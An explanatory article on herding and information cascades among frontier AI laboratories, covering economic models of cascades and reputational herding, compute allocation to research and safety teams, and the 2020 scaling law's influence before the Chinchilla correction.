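# Herding on single research results at frontier AI laboratories

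## What herding means in AI research

Herding occurs when many people make the same choice because others have made it, so the choice appears to have more independent evidence behind it than it does. Economists developed the idea to explain the behaviour of investors and consumers, but it also applies to researchers. In artificial intelligence (AI), it matters most at the frontier laboratories, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general models. There are few of them, they watch one another closely, and they sometimes reorganise their research around a single influential finding.

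Suppose one laboratory publishes a rule for training models, and within a year five laboratories use it. If each of the five ran its own experiments and arrived at the rule separately, there are roughly five pieces of evidence that the rule works. If one ran the experiments and the other four trusted its paper, there is only one. Most real cases probably fall somewhere between, since a laboratory that borrows a rule will usually try it out first. But a trial that reuses the original set-up will repeat any mistake in that set-up.

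### Herding and the things that look like it

Imagine hikers in snow who reach a fork with no signpost. One branch leads to a hut, and each hiker has a faint idea of which one, from a half-remembered map or a whiff of smoke. That idea is a private signal, meaning evidence that one person or team has and others cannot see directly. The first two hikers each go left on a hunch. The third is inclined to go right, but sees two sets of tracks, reasons that two people probably had grounds for going left, and follows them. Everyone who comes later does the same, so forty sets of tracks would reflect only two people's hunches. Economists call this an information cascade, a sequence of choices in which people rationally follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so that later choices add no information.

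The same forty tracks could have other explanations. All forty hikers may have carried good maps. This would be informed convergence, in which many people choose alike because each has seen or produced good evidence. Or the hikers may have been professional guides, who know that clients forgive a guide for getting lost on the beaten path but fire one who gets lost alone. Following others for that reason is reputational herding. Or a fallen tree may have blocked the right-hand branch. This would be a common cause, a shared constraint that makes people choose alike without imitating each other.

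So the tracks alone do not show herding. Herding also does not show that the hut lies to the right. The first two hunches may have been good, in which case the followers got indoors sooner than if they had stopped to argue. But if the followers were herding, the fortieth set of tracks should give anyone less confidence that the hut lies that way.

A cascade can happen only when people see what others do but not what they know, and frontier laboratories come close to meeting that condition. METR, an outside evaluation group with unusual access to Anthropic, wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Rivals therefore saw METR's conclusions without most of that evidence.

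Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list several ways ideas still get out of laboratories: publications and rumours, training on the output of a rival's model, working back from a model's behaviour to how its maker built it, and learning that something is possible. These routes differ a good deal in how much evidence they provide. A paper can include the data, while a rumour conveys little beyond the fact that somebody made a choice. A working product proves that something can be done but doesn't show which ingredient made it possible.

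Common causes are easy to find in this industry. The leading companies all need scarce chips, and they all want the customers who pay for AI that writes computer code. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, said in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg story, that top laboratories think they must build the best coding model because none wants to come second in the race to human-level AI. The laboratories also hire from the same pool of people. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview, that Meta had tried to recruit half of Chen's direct reports. They all declined, though Meta did hire others from OpenAI. Hiring is hard to classify because researchers who change employers bring evidence as well as habits.

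Reputational herding is harder to document because nobody announces it, but the incentive is clear. Investors judge a research director more harshly for falling behind after ignoring the method every rival uses than for falling behind while using it.

Chen also gave an example of laboratories converging on what may have been the right approach. More than two years before the interview, OpenAI had decided to train language models to reason. Chen called this "a very unpopular bet at the time", because the existing methods were working well. According to Chen, nobody would have disputed the decision by late 2025. Chen has an interest in remembering it that way, but if the account is right, the laboratories that adopted reasoning later made the right choice, whatever their reasons.

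### What a laboratory allocates, and who decides

A frontier laboratory has a limited number of researchers, limited computing time ("compute") for experiments, and room for only a few very large training runs. Its research portfolio is how it divides people, money and compute among approaches. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

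Only a small share of research compute goes into the run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu put the share at 9.6% of about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% of $141 million and 12.3% of $216 million for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The research group Epoch AI published all three estimates. It took the Chinese spending totals from stock-market filings and worked out the OpenAI split from reports of the company's expenses and its own estimates of training costs. The estimates are very uncertain, but in each case most of the money went to running experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never released. Chen likewise said that OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for training the final product.

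That leaves a laboratory largely free to pursue different research directions. The figures are not evidence that it does, because the remainder includes both trial runs for the next flagship model and projects that might make that model obsolete.

At OpenAI, senior leaders decide how to divide the compute. Every one to two months, Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects for a research staff of about 500. Researchers apply to senior executives for computing credits. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times story published in The Irish Times, cites people close to the company who said that applicants working on anything other than language models were often refused credits or given too few to test their ideas. Chen denied that the company was turning away from long-term work and said that such research still took the majority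 of its compute, with hundreds of bottom-up projects. Both accounts could be true, since a company can spend most of its compute on long-term research that is nearly all about language models.

The same story describes a dispute that shows how hard it is to identify herding from outside. Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, wanted more staff and compute to study continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning without losing what it already knows. The leadership refused, and Tworek left in January 2026. People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific scientific approach and thought the existing design was more promising. If so, Pachocki was exercising judgement rather than herding, even though the decision kept OpenAI on the same path as its competitors.

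Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories until 2023, gave each researcher credits to buy chip time in an internal market where the price moved with demand. Colleagues pooled credits and used one another's during holidays or overnight. An unusual project could survive as long as a few people would spend credits on it. Google then merged Brain with the more top-down DeepMind. The Star reports that a pool of chip time for individual researchers still exists but shrinks when the company is training a large model. It also reports that researchers who want more now tend to pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main model. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said some researchers at top laboratories work on language models, whatever their own interests, because the laboratory has made these models the priority. He said this work is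 the way to get compute and promotion, and those who decline it may get no chips at all.

Most of the people quoted about Google left to found or join start-ups and are not neutral. Google says it balances the needs of current customers against long-term research. The Decoder, citing CNBC, reports that Google plans its computing capacity years ahead, although a source said priorities can change with little notice.

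When a handful of executives decide what hundreds of people work on, the number of people working on an approach is a poor guide to how many independent judgements support it. If five laboratories with thousands of researchers adopt the same approach, that may reflect only five independent decisions, or fewer if the executives were watching each other.

### How a safety team's position differs

Capability teams try to make models better at tasks. Safety teams try to prevent models from causing harm, including by finding dangerous behaviour before a model goes into use. Both use the same pool of compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two.

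Safety teams have sometimes lost that contest. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to a new team called Superalignment, which was to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got close to that share. They said executives set its budget quarterly and routinely turned down its requests for more in between, and nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly that it had at times been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members, within a year of the promise.

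In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic cautioned, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the whole effort. The share also depends on how safety work is distinguished from capability work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) would count anything that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety, and they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give.

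Herding may depend more on feedback than on budget. A bad idea about training tends to show up in the next model's test scores, but a safety method often targets a failure that has not happened yet, so a method that does not work can seem credible for a long time. A team of 25 also cannot pursue many approaches at once, and one fashionable method could occupy most of its members. However, much safety research needs little compute, so universities and non-profit groups should find it easier to check than a claim about the largest training runs.

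### Some terms from model training

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets their values by having the model predict text, which is split into word fragments called tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes, roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations, as does training one with 20 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. A laboratory with that much compute has to choose between them, and the compute-optimal choice is the one that gives the lowest error.

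A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its parameters, tokens or training compute. Researchers fit it on many small models and extend it to a large one that they can afford to train only once. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes an Anthropic team, Science of Scaling, whose job is to reduce uncertainty in this way before the company commits the compute. Using another laboratory's published law is also tempting because checking it properly takes many expensive training runs. OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 published scaling laws that implied quite different ways to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens.

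Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Anthropic's *Research* page presents it as a foundation for AI safety. The hope is that people who can read a model's internals could catch problems that do not show in its answers.

### Five questions for any case

Deciding whether a particular convergence was herding takes some history: who knew what, and when.

1. How many independent tests stood behind the result when others committed? The date is important. Tests that came after the rush may vindicate it, but they cannot have been the reason for it. Several experiments by one team on one family of models count for little more than one.

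2. Did followers see the evidence, or only others' choices? A laboratory that read the data and found it convincing is in a different position from one that heard a rival was hiring for the topic.

3. Was there a common cause? If the same chips, benchmarks or customers would have pushed every laboratory the same way with no knowledge of the others, imitation explains little.

4. Who corrected the result, and how fast? A cascade rests on thin evidence, so one good public test can overturn it. Somebody must have both the compute to run that test and a motive to publish it.

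5. What did the convergence cost or gain? Following can be a bargain. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier should be able to learn what works from the leaders and skip much of the experimenting. MiniMax's spending fits that idea and Z.ai's does not, so the saving remains unproven. The costs are harder to see, because they consist largely of work that nobody did. Dai concluded that Google would not give a project on visual reasoning enough compute, and left to found a company that pursues it. When a large training run led Google to pause some research for about a quarter in 2024, other people simply gave up their projects.

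## How rational researchers can converge on the wrong answer

Each of the forty hikers at the snowy fork chose sensibly, but all of them could have ended up on the wrong path. In two independent papers from 1992, economists worked out how this happens and how often to expect it.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of a hundred people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A. That cancels the second person's own tip for B, so the 51% decides and the second person also goes to A. The second person would have chosen A with either tip, so the third learns nothing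 from that choice and reasons the same way. All hundred people eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Banerjee calls the damage a "herd externality". The second person loses nothing by joining the first, but everyone who chooses later misses the information a different choice would have revealed. Nobody in the story is foolish or likes conformity for its own sake. Banerjee suggests that academics who work on a "hot" topic may be influenced in the same way.

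### A cascade, step by step

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, built a model in which the error rate is easy to calculate. Suppose laboratories decide one after another whether to adopt a new training method, which at the outset is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each laboratory runs a private experiment that is right 70% of the time. It sees earlier laboratories' decisions but not their results, and it tosses a coin when its evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the method is in fact worse.

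The first laboratory has only its own experiment to go on, so it adopts the method by mistake 30% of the time. The second can infer from the first one's choice what its experiment showed. If its own experiment agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two results cancel and it tosses a coin. Both laboratories adopt the method 19.5% of the time, either because both experiments are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%) or because only the first is wrong and the second laboratory's coin toss favors adoption (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 10.5%). By the same arithmetic, both correctly reject the method 59.5% of the time, and they split the remaining 21% of the time.

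A third laboratory may see two others adopt the method but get an unfavourable result from its own experiment. Two adoptions are about three times as likely if the method is good as if it is bad (59.5% against 19.5%), which outweighs the laboratory's own result, at odds of seven to three against. The method still has a 57% chance of being better, so the laboratory adopts it. It would also have adopted after a favourable experiment, so the fourth laboratory learns nothing about the method from its decision. The fourth and every later laboratory are therefore in the same position as the third.

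If the first two laboratories disagree, their results cancel and the third is in the same position as the first. The overall chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 ÷ (1 − 0.21), or 24.7%. For experiments with accuracy p, the general formula is (1 − p)(2 − p) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)].

A laboratory that ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, and watching any number of rivals lowers its error rate by only about five percentage points. If nine laboratories pooled their experiments and went with the majority, they would be wrong 9.9% of the time. Pooling even three experiments gives an error rate of 21.6%, which is lower than that of a cascade with a thousand adopters. In this example, a cascade has already begun after two laboratories 79% of the time, and after four 96% of the time. Imitation barely helps when the evidence is weaker. If each experiment is right 55% of the time,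 the cascade is wrong 43% of the time, compared with 45% for a laboratory acting alone.

A small difference in quality between laboratories can make herding worse. Suppose everyone knows that the first laboratory's experiments are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. If the second laboratory's result conflicts with the first's, it no longer tosses a coin, because the first result outweighs its own. It follows the first laboratory, as do all the others, so the whole field relies on one experiment with a 29% chance of being wrong. A public result has the same effect if it is slightly more reliable than anyone's private evidence and comes out before anyone has decided. An influential paper can therefore reduce the evidence behind a field's choice, even though the paper is good evidence.

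Research usually offers more than two options. Banerjee's formal model has a continuous range of options, only one of which is right. Some people have a tip, which is either exactly right or worthless. If half the people have tips and half the tips are right, a quarter of the crowd holds the right answer, but there is still a one-in-three chance that nobody chooses it, however large the crowd.

### Why one public test can break a cascade

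In the worked example, forty adoptions are no better evidence than two. Suppose someone then publishes a test that went against the method, and the test is as reliable as one laboratory's private experiment. The odds in favour of the method fall from about 3 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. The next laboratory will now reject the method if its own experiment also went badly, and will still adopt it if the experiment went well. Its decision depends on its private evidence again, so later laboratories can learn from it.

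The public test could be much weaker and still have this effect. In the example, it needs to be right only 57% of the time. It would have to be right about 88% of the time to make all later laboratories reject the method at once, whatever their own experiments showed.

A few such tests help a great deal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated what happens along a queue of 1,000 people whose private evidence is right 75% of the time. Without public information, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal along the queue raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. Public information that arrives after a cascade has begun can only help, because people's choices have already stopped revealing their private evidence. A result that comes out before anyone has decided can displace the information those choices would have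 carried.

This fragility helps distinguish cascades from other kinds of uniformity. When people conform because others punish dissent, or because a tool becomes more useful as more people use it, each new adopter makes the pattern harder to break, but new adopters don't have that effect in a cascade.

Real people may not reason so carefully, though. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes models in which people treat each earlier choice as an independent judgement when most were imitations. These people grow more confident as the crowd grows and may end up so certain of the wrong answer that a modest public test would not change their minds. But overconfidence in one's own evidence can help, because people who trust their evidence too much act on it and so reveal it to everyone else.

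### When wrong cascades disappear

The basic model assumes a limit on how convincing any one experiment can be. In the example, the limit is odds of seven to three, and two adoptions are enough to exceed it. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) examines other kinds of evidence. A 1996 version of the paper states that a wrong herd can arise if and only if the strength of private evidence has a fixed upper bound. Without a bound, somebody eventually gets a result that outweighs the crowd, however large the crowd is. When that person goes against the crowd, the others can infer that the reason must have been strong.

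The 2021 survey points out that learning of this kind can be extremely slow, and that no data could distinguish very rare, very strong evidence from evidence that never occurs. The result also fails if private evidence costs even a little to obtain. In the simple model, the second laboratory would gain nothing by paying for an experiment, because its result could at most cancel the first laboratory's and leave a tie. It therefore copies the first laboratory, as does every later one, so only the first ever runs an experiment.

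Finer choices can also help, because how much somebody chooses to invest may reveal almost everything about their confidence, while a yes-or-no decision reveals very little. The survey works through a case in which people choose a point between 0 and 1, the truth is at one end, and the penalty grows disproportionately with the size of the error. With private evidence that is right 70% of the time, going from three options to five reduces the typical long-run error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. Going from two options to three doesn't help, because the first person picks the middle to avoid a large error, regardless of their evidence, and everybody afterwards does the same. A laboratory that responds to every new idea with the same small pilot project gives its rivals just as little information.

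Wrong cascades often end once people can see how earlier choices turned out, but the survey gives a simple counterexample. Option A yields either 1 or −1, and option B yields either 2 or −2. Early evidence favours A, someone tries it, and everyone sees that it yields 1. People may then go on choosing A forever without finding out that B would have yielded 2, because A's results don't show how well B would work.

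### Why managers prefer to be wrong together

Everyone so far has cared only about choosing correctly, but research directors also care what boards and investors think of them. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that this concern can lead managers to copy one another and ignore their own good evidence. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment. Each is either able or not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Able managers get real information about the investment, while the others get noise. Employers eventually learn whether the investment was good and revise their opinion of each manager.

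Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides, works through a version in which two able managers always get the same information. Suppose half of all managers are able, an able manager's information is right 70% of the time, and the investment is as likely to be good as bad. The first manager has declined to invest. If employers assume that both managers act on their own information, this is how likely they will think it that the second manager is able:

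| Second manager's choice | It turns out right | It turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Also declines | 64% | 53% |
| Invests | 47% | 20% |

A manager who dissents and turns out to be right ends up with a worse reputation than one who goes along and turns out to be wrong. This is because two able managers would have seen the same thing, so any disagreement proves that at least one of them is not able. If the first manager declines to invest and the second manager's information favours investing, the two managers' information cancels out and the chances are even. The second manager's expected reputation is then 33% from investing and 58% from declining, so the second manager also declines. Employers who understand this will learn nothing from that decision, and the second manager's information goes unused.

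Scharfstein and Stein believed that the effect required able managers to have correlated information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that it does so only in a special case. For instance, if the investment looks more likely than not to succeed from the start and the first manager invests, the second will too, even when their information is independent. Correlation strengthens the tendency to herd, which is relevant to laboratories that hire from one another and read the same papers, since their directors' mistakes are likely to be correlated.

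A director's reputation also matters. According to the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, people with high reputations herd less because they trust their own evidence more and can better survive a bad outcome. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003) note that concern for reputation can also push managers away from the crowd. For example, the founder of a new laboratory has some reason to be different, because they have to explain to investors why another laboratory is needed.

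A weak public test can break a cascade, but it probably would not end reputational herding. Directors may all privately doubt a method and still wait for someone else to drop it first. They need a result strong enough that nobody would blame them for acting on it.

### Dividing researchers between approaches

Even if researchers shared all their evidence, the best choice for each of them might not be the best for the field. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this point in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). If everyone agrees that one approach is the most promising, each researcher who wants to find the answer has reason to work on it. But the tenth team on an approach usually adds less than the first team would add on a rival approach.

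Suppose six teams can each work on one of two approaches to a problem. Approach A has a 60% chance of being workable and approach B a 40% chance, independently of each other. If an approach is workable, each team on it has an independent 50% chance of getting it to work. With all six teams on A, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59.1%, and the sixth team adds less than one percentage point of that. Moving one team to B raises the chance to 66.5%, and moving a second raises it to 69.4%. An even split is slightly worse, at 69.1%. Yet a team that cares only about its own chance of success will stay with A, where that chance is 30%, compared with 20% on B.

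Kitcher concluded that researchers who want credit may divide up the work better than researchers who want only the truth. Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argued that it makes sense to give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, because a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, and that this custom pushes researchers towards a good division of labour.

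Rewarding whoever is first works in the example, up to a point. If everyone who succeeds has an equal chance of being first, a team in a crowd of six on A can expect 9.8% of the credit, while a team alone on B can expect 11.9%. One team therefore moves to B. A second team would lose expected credit by following, so the teams settle at five on A and one on B, which is better than six and none but short of the ideal. Similarly, in Banerjee's model, a larger prize for being first means that a crowd must be bigger before people with contrary evidence join it.

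For AI laboratories, the size of this effect depends on how well a laboratory does when it comes second. If it can copy a rival's method six months later and keep most of its customers, the rival gains little from having tried something different.

### How communication can end a search too early

In Kitcher's model the chances are fixed and known, but researchers usually have to discover them by trying things, and they learn only about the things they try. Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal modelled this in *Learning from Neighbours* (1998). In their model, people repeatedly choose whichever option looks best, given their own results and their neighbours'. They found that a community can settle on the wrong option when everybody watches the same small group, because a run of bad luck in that group misleads everyone at once.

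Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to apply the model to scientists and found that, in some contexts, communities whose members knew more about one another's results reached a conclusion faster but were more often wrong.

In a simplified example, an old method works 50% of the time and a new one works 55% of the time, but nobody knows that yet. Five laboratories each try the new method ten times and drop it if it succeeds in fewer than half of the trials. A laboratory that sees only its own results will drop the better method about 26% of the time, but all five will do so only about once in 800 cases. Any laboratory that keeps going will collect more data and can persuade the others later. If the five pool their fifty trials at the start and apply the same rule, the chance of dropping the better method is about 20%, but all five then drop it together and none collects the data that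 could reveal the mistake.

Disagreeing for a while helps the laboratories avoid settling on the wrong answer. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman showed that stubbornness can sustain this disagreement, as poor communication can. Researchers who begin with strong opinions keep testing their favourite method after a few bad results. But a community that is both stubborn and poorly connected does badly, because it may never agree.

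This result does not justify advising scientists to talk less. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with other settings and found that less communication helps only in a narrow range of them, where the two methods are nearly equal, there are few researchers, and each round of tests produces little data. When the problem is easier, more communication is better. In a preprint of the paper, they call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". Zollman's later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), describes the relation between networks and belief as "quite complex".

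Frontier laboratories may be in that narrow range for some questions and outside it for others. There are few of them, and full-scale tests are so expensive that each can run only a handful. But comparing two training recipes on small models can produce a lot of precise data, so there is little reason to limit communication on questions of that kind.

### How well the models fit frontier laboratories

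Frontier laboratories come close to meeting the cascade model's central condition, because they usually see their rivals' choices but not their rivals' experiments. They also have a financial reason to imitate, since a laboratory can copy a competitor's decision for nothing but has to justify spending millions of dollars to check it.

Laboratories can choose when to decide, whereas the basic model fixes the order. The 2021 survey describes a version in which people differ in how good their information is and may delay. The best-informed person has the least to gain from waiting and moves first, and everyone else follows immediately. A long quiet period then ends in a sudden rush based on one person's evidence. A laboratory with far more compute than its rivals could be that first mover. A convincing public result would also produce a sudden rush, so a rush alone doesn't prove that a cascade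 occurred.

The basic model leaves out the measurable results that training runs give. A laboratory that adopts a bad training method will see poor test scores and can switch to another, whereas a diner in Banerjee's example chooses only once. Cascades on methods that fail should therefore be short, but cascades on methods that work reasonably well could last for years, because nobody runs the large experiment that would show an alternative to be better. A large run also combines many changes, so a good result doesn't show which of them caused it. Safety research often lacks even this feedback, so a useless method can stay in use there, as the basic model predicts.

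Secrecy can also make laboratories diverge. Banerjee showed that a large community may do better if its first few members choose without seeing each other's choices, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch made a similar suggestion. The early members' choices then reveal their own evidence, which everyone later can use. A laboratory that keeps its plans secret unintentionally gives its rivals the same benefit, provided the plans eventually come out.

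The difference could be large for a field with only a few laboratories. In the earlier example, where experiments are right 70% of the time, five laboratories that knew nothing of each other's decisions would all make the same mistake about once in 400 cases. If they decide in turn and watch each other, all five go wrong whenever the first two do, which is 19.5% of the time. Watching makes each laboratory slightly more accurate on average, but it also makes it about eighty times as likely that all five are wrong.

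Real laboratories would not do so well in isolation, because shared benchmarks, public papers and former colleagues keep their mistakes from being independent. They would also waste money repeating one another's failed experiments. In practice, their secrecy protects experimental results better than it protects the news that a laboratory has changed direction, and that news is enough to cause a cascade.

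## The 2020 scaling law and the race to larger models

In January 2020 ten researchers, most of them at OpenAI, published a rule for dividing up training compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model and very little into more text. Over the next two years several companies built much larger models and hardly increased the amount of text. DeepMind then showed with its Chinchilla model that the rule was wrong. But the companies never did what the rule recommended, which makes this a less clear case of herding on a single result than it looks.

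### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

The team trained many language models, ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Error fell along smooth curves as the models grew. With plenty of text, doubling the parameters lowered the error by about 5%, whatever the starting size. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference.

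Larger models also learned more from each token, so it seemed wasteful to train a small model until it stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that researchers usually trained until the error was within about 2% of its final level. A model 2.7 times as large, stopped when its error was still 10% above its final level, would reach the same error with 65% less compute.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" used these measurements to derive the best way to split compute between model size and training text, and said that "big models may be more important than big data." It found that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should make its model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. With a thousand times the compute, it should make the model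 about 155 times larger but use only 6.5 times as much text.

### The models that followed

OpenAI acted on this almost at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest model in the January study, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. A chart caption in the paper cites the scaling-law paper as the reason: "we train much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". All ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper also worked on GPT-3, so the decision to build it doesn't count as an independent judgement in favour of the rule.

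Other companies followed in 2021. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, built Jurassic-1 with 178 billion parameters. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion. In December DeepMind described Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number of tokens as GPT-3. DeepMind corrected the rule a few months later in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and blamed the field's habit of enlarging models "whilst keeping the amount of training data constant".

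Later accounts usually attribute this to the rule. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, write that the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, including Jurassic-1. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, connect the rule to the years in which developers put more into model size and less into data. A 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, also presents GPT-3 as a consequence of the rule.

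### Following the rule or copying GPT-3

The rule is easy to try out on Gopher. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give it in this form, where C is the training compute in FLOP:

- parameters = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73
- tokens = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, which Porian and colleagues put at 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP. (For Gopher, 6 × parameters × tokens gives 5.0 × 10²³.) For 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, the 2020 formulas give roughly 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. Gopher had about a third as many parameters and was trained on two and a half times as many tokens.

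OpenAI didn't follow its own researchers' rule closely either. For GPT-3's budget of about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the formulas give about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, so GPT-3 was a third of the recommended size and was trained on three times the recommended text. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only about 20% more compute, but GPT-3 was below that range. They had also mentioned that hardware limits how large a model can be and that a smaller model is cheaper to run, both of which are reasons to go smaller.

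The change from GPT-3 to Gopher doesn't fit the rule either. Gopher took 1.6 times as much compute, which under the rule would have meant scaling GPT-3 up to about 250 billion parameters and 340 billion tokens. DeepMind instead put the whole increase into parameters and added no text, though both models were trained on more text overall than the rule called for.

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, though no scaling law recommends that number as a fixed amount. DeepMind trained Gopher on the same number, which was only 12.8% of the roughly 2.35 trillion tokens it had collected, so it was not short of text. Jurassic-1's parameter count is within 2% of GPT-3's. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the paper on Gopher, describes GPT-3 as the practical realisation of the gains that scaling laws had predicted. These details suggest that developers took the general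 lesson that size matters most from the 2020 paper and the actual quantities from GPT-3, although they do not prove copying.

There are more innocent explanations. OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes and DeepMind trained six, all on 300 billion tokens. Keeping the amount of text fixed isolates the effect of size, and using the same amount as GPT-3 makes comparison with it easier. Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell cloud computing and chips, may have wanted to advertise that they could train such a large model at all. Their paper, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), deals first with the infrastructure for training it.

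If developers did copy GPT-3's quantities, they copied a choice with very little evidence behind it. Brown and colleagues found that error kept falling roughly as predicted over another hundredfold increase in compute. This was good evidence that scaling up worked, but it didn't show how best to split compute between model size and training text, because none of the eight models tested a smaller network with more text at equal compute. To match the compute of the full GPT-3, OpenAI would have had to train its 13-billion-parameter version on about 4 trillion tokens, eight times as many as it had collected. Scaling up with GPT-3's split kept improving results while a better split went untried.

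### Early signs of trouble

Kaplan and colleagues were the first to report a problem with their own rule. Under the rule, training text grew as compute to the power 0.27, but their experiments on overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of a limited text, implied that it should grow as compute to the power 0.54. If both were right, a large enough model would have to perform better than its training text allowed. They calculated that this would happen at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so their laws had to break down at or before that point.

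"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" conjectured that the crossing point marked the best performance that Transformers, the type of network behind all these models, could reach. It did not treat the crossing as a sign that the 0.27 might be wrong. It described the point as many orders of magnitude away, but four months later GPT-3 used more than a third of the compute predicted for that point.

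The paper has other warnings. Its authors had no theory to explain the scaling laws, so they found it hard to say when to trust them. They acknowledged that they might have failed to tune an important setting and had not tried higher learning rates on short runs. They also noted that Hestness and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in 2017, in which data had to grow faster than model size.

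A follow-up later in 2020, by Henighan and many of the same people, seemed to support the rule. It covered several kinds of data besides text and again found an exponent of about 0.73. According to Porian and colleagues, it also repeated two of the original study's mistakes, so it added less independent evidence than it appeared to.

DeepMind's own evidence came from Gopher, its flagship model. Rae and colleagues reported in an appendix that results for their models between 417 million and 7.1 billion parameters fell roughly on a straight line, as a scaling law predicts, but that Gopher did noticeably worse than the line. They suggested that Gopher was under-trained or that the trend changed at that size. About three months later, an overlapping group at DeepMind published the correction to the 2020 scaling law. The group had the compute to run the test and a reason to do so, since Gopher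 had disappointed.

Outsiders compared the two laws. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post from about two months after the correction, pointed out that they differ in form as well as in their exponents. In Kaplan's law the error keeps falling towards zero, while in DeepMind's it levels off at 1.69. Its author thought most people had missed this, but a commenter replied that several forums had discussed the conflict at length when the Chinchilla results came out.

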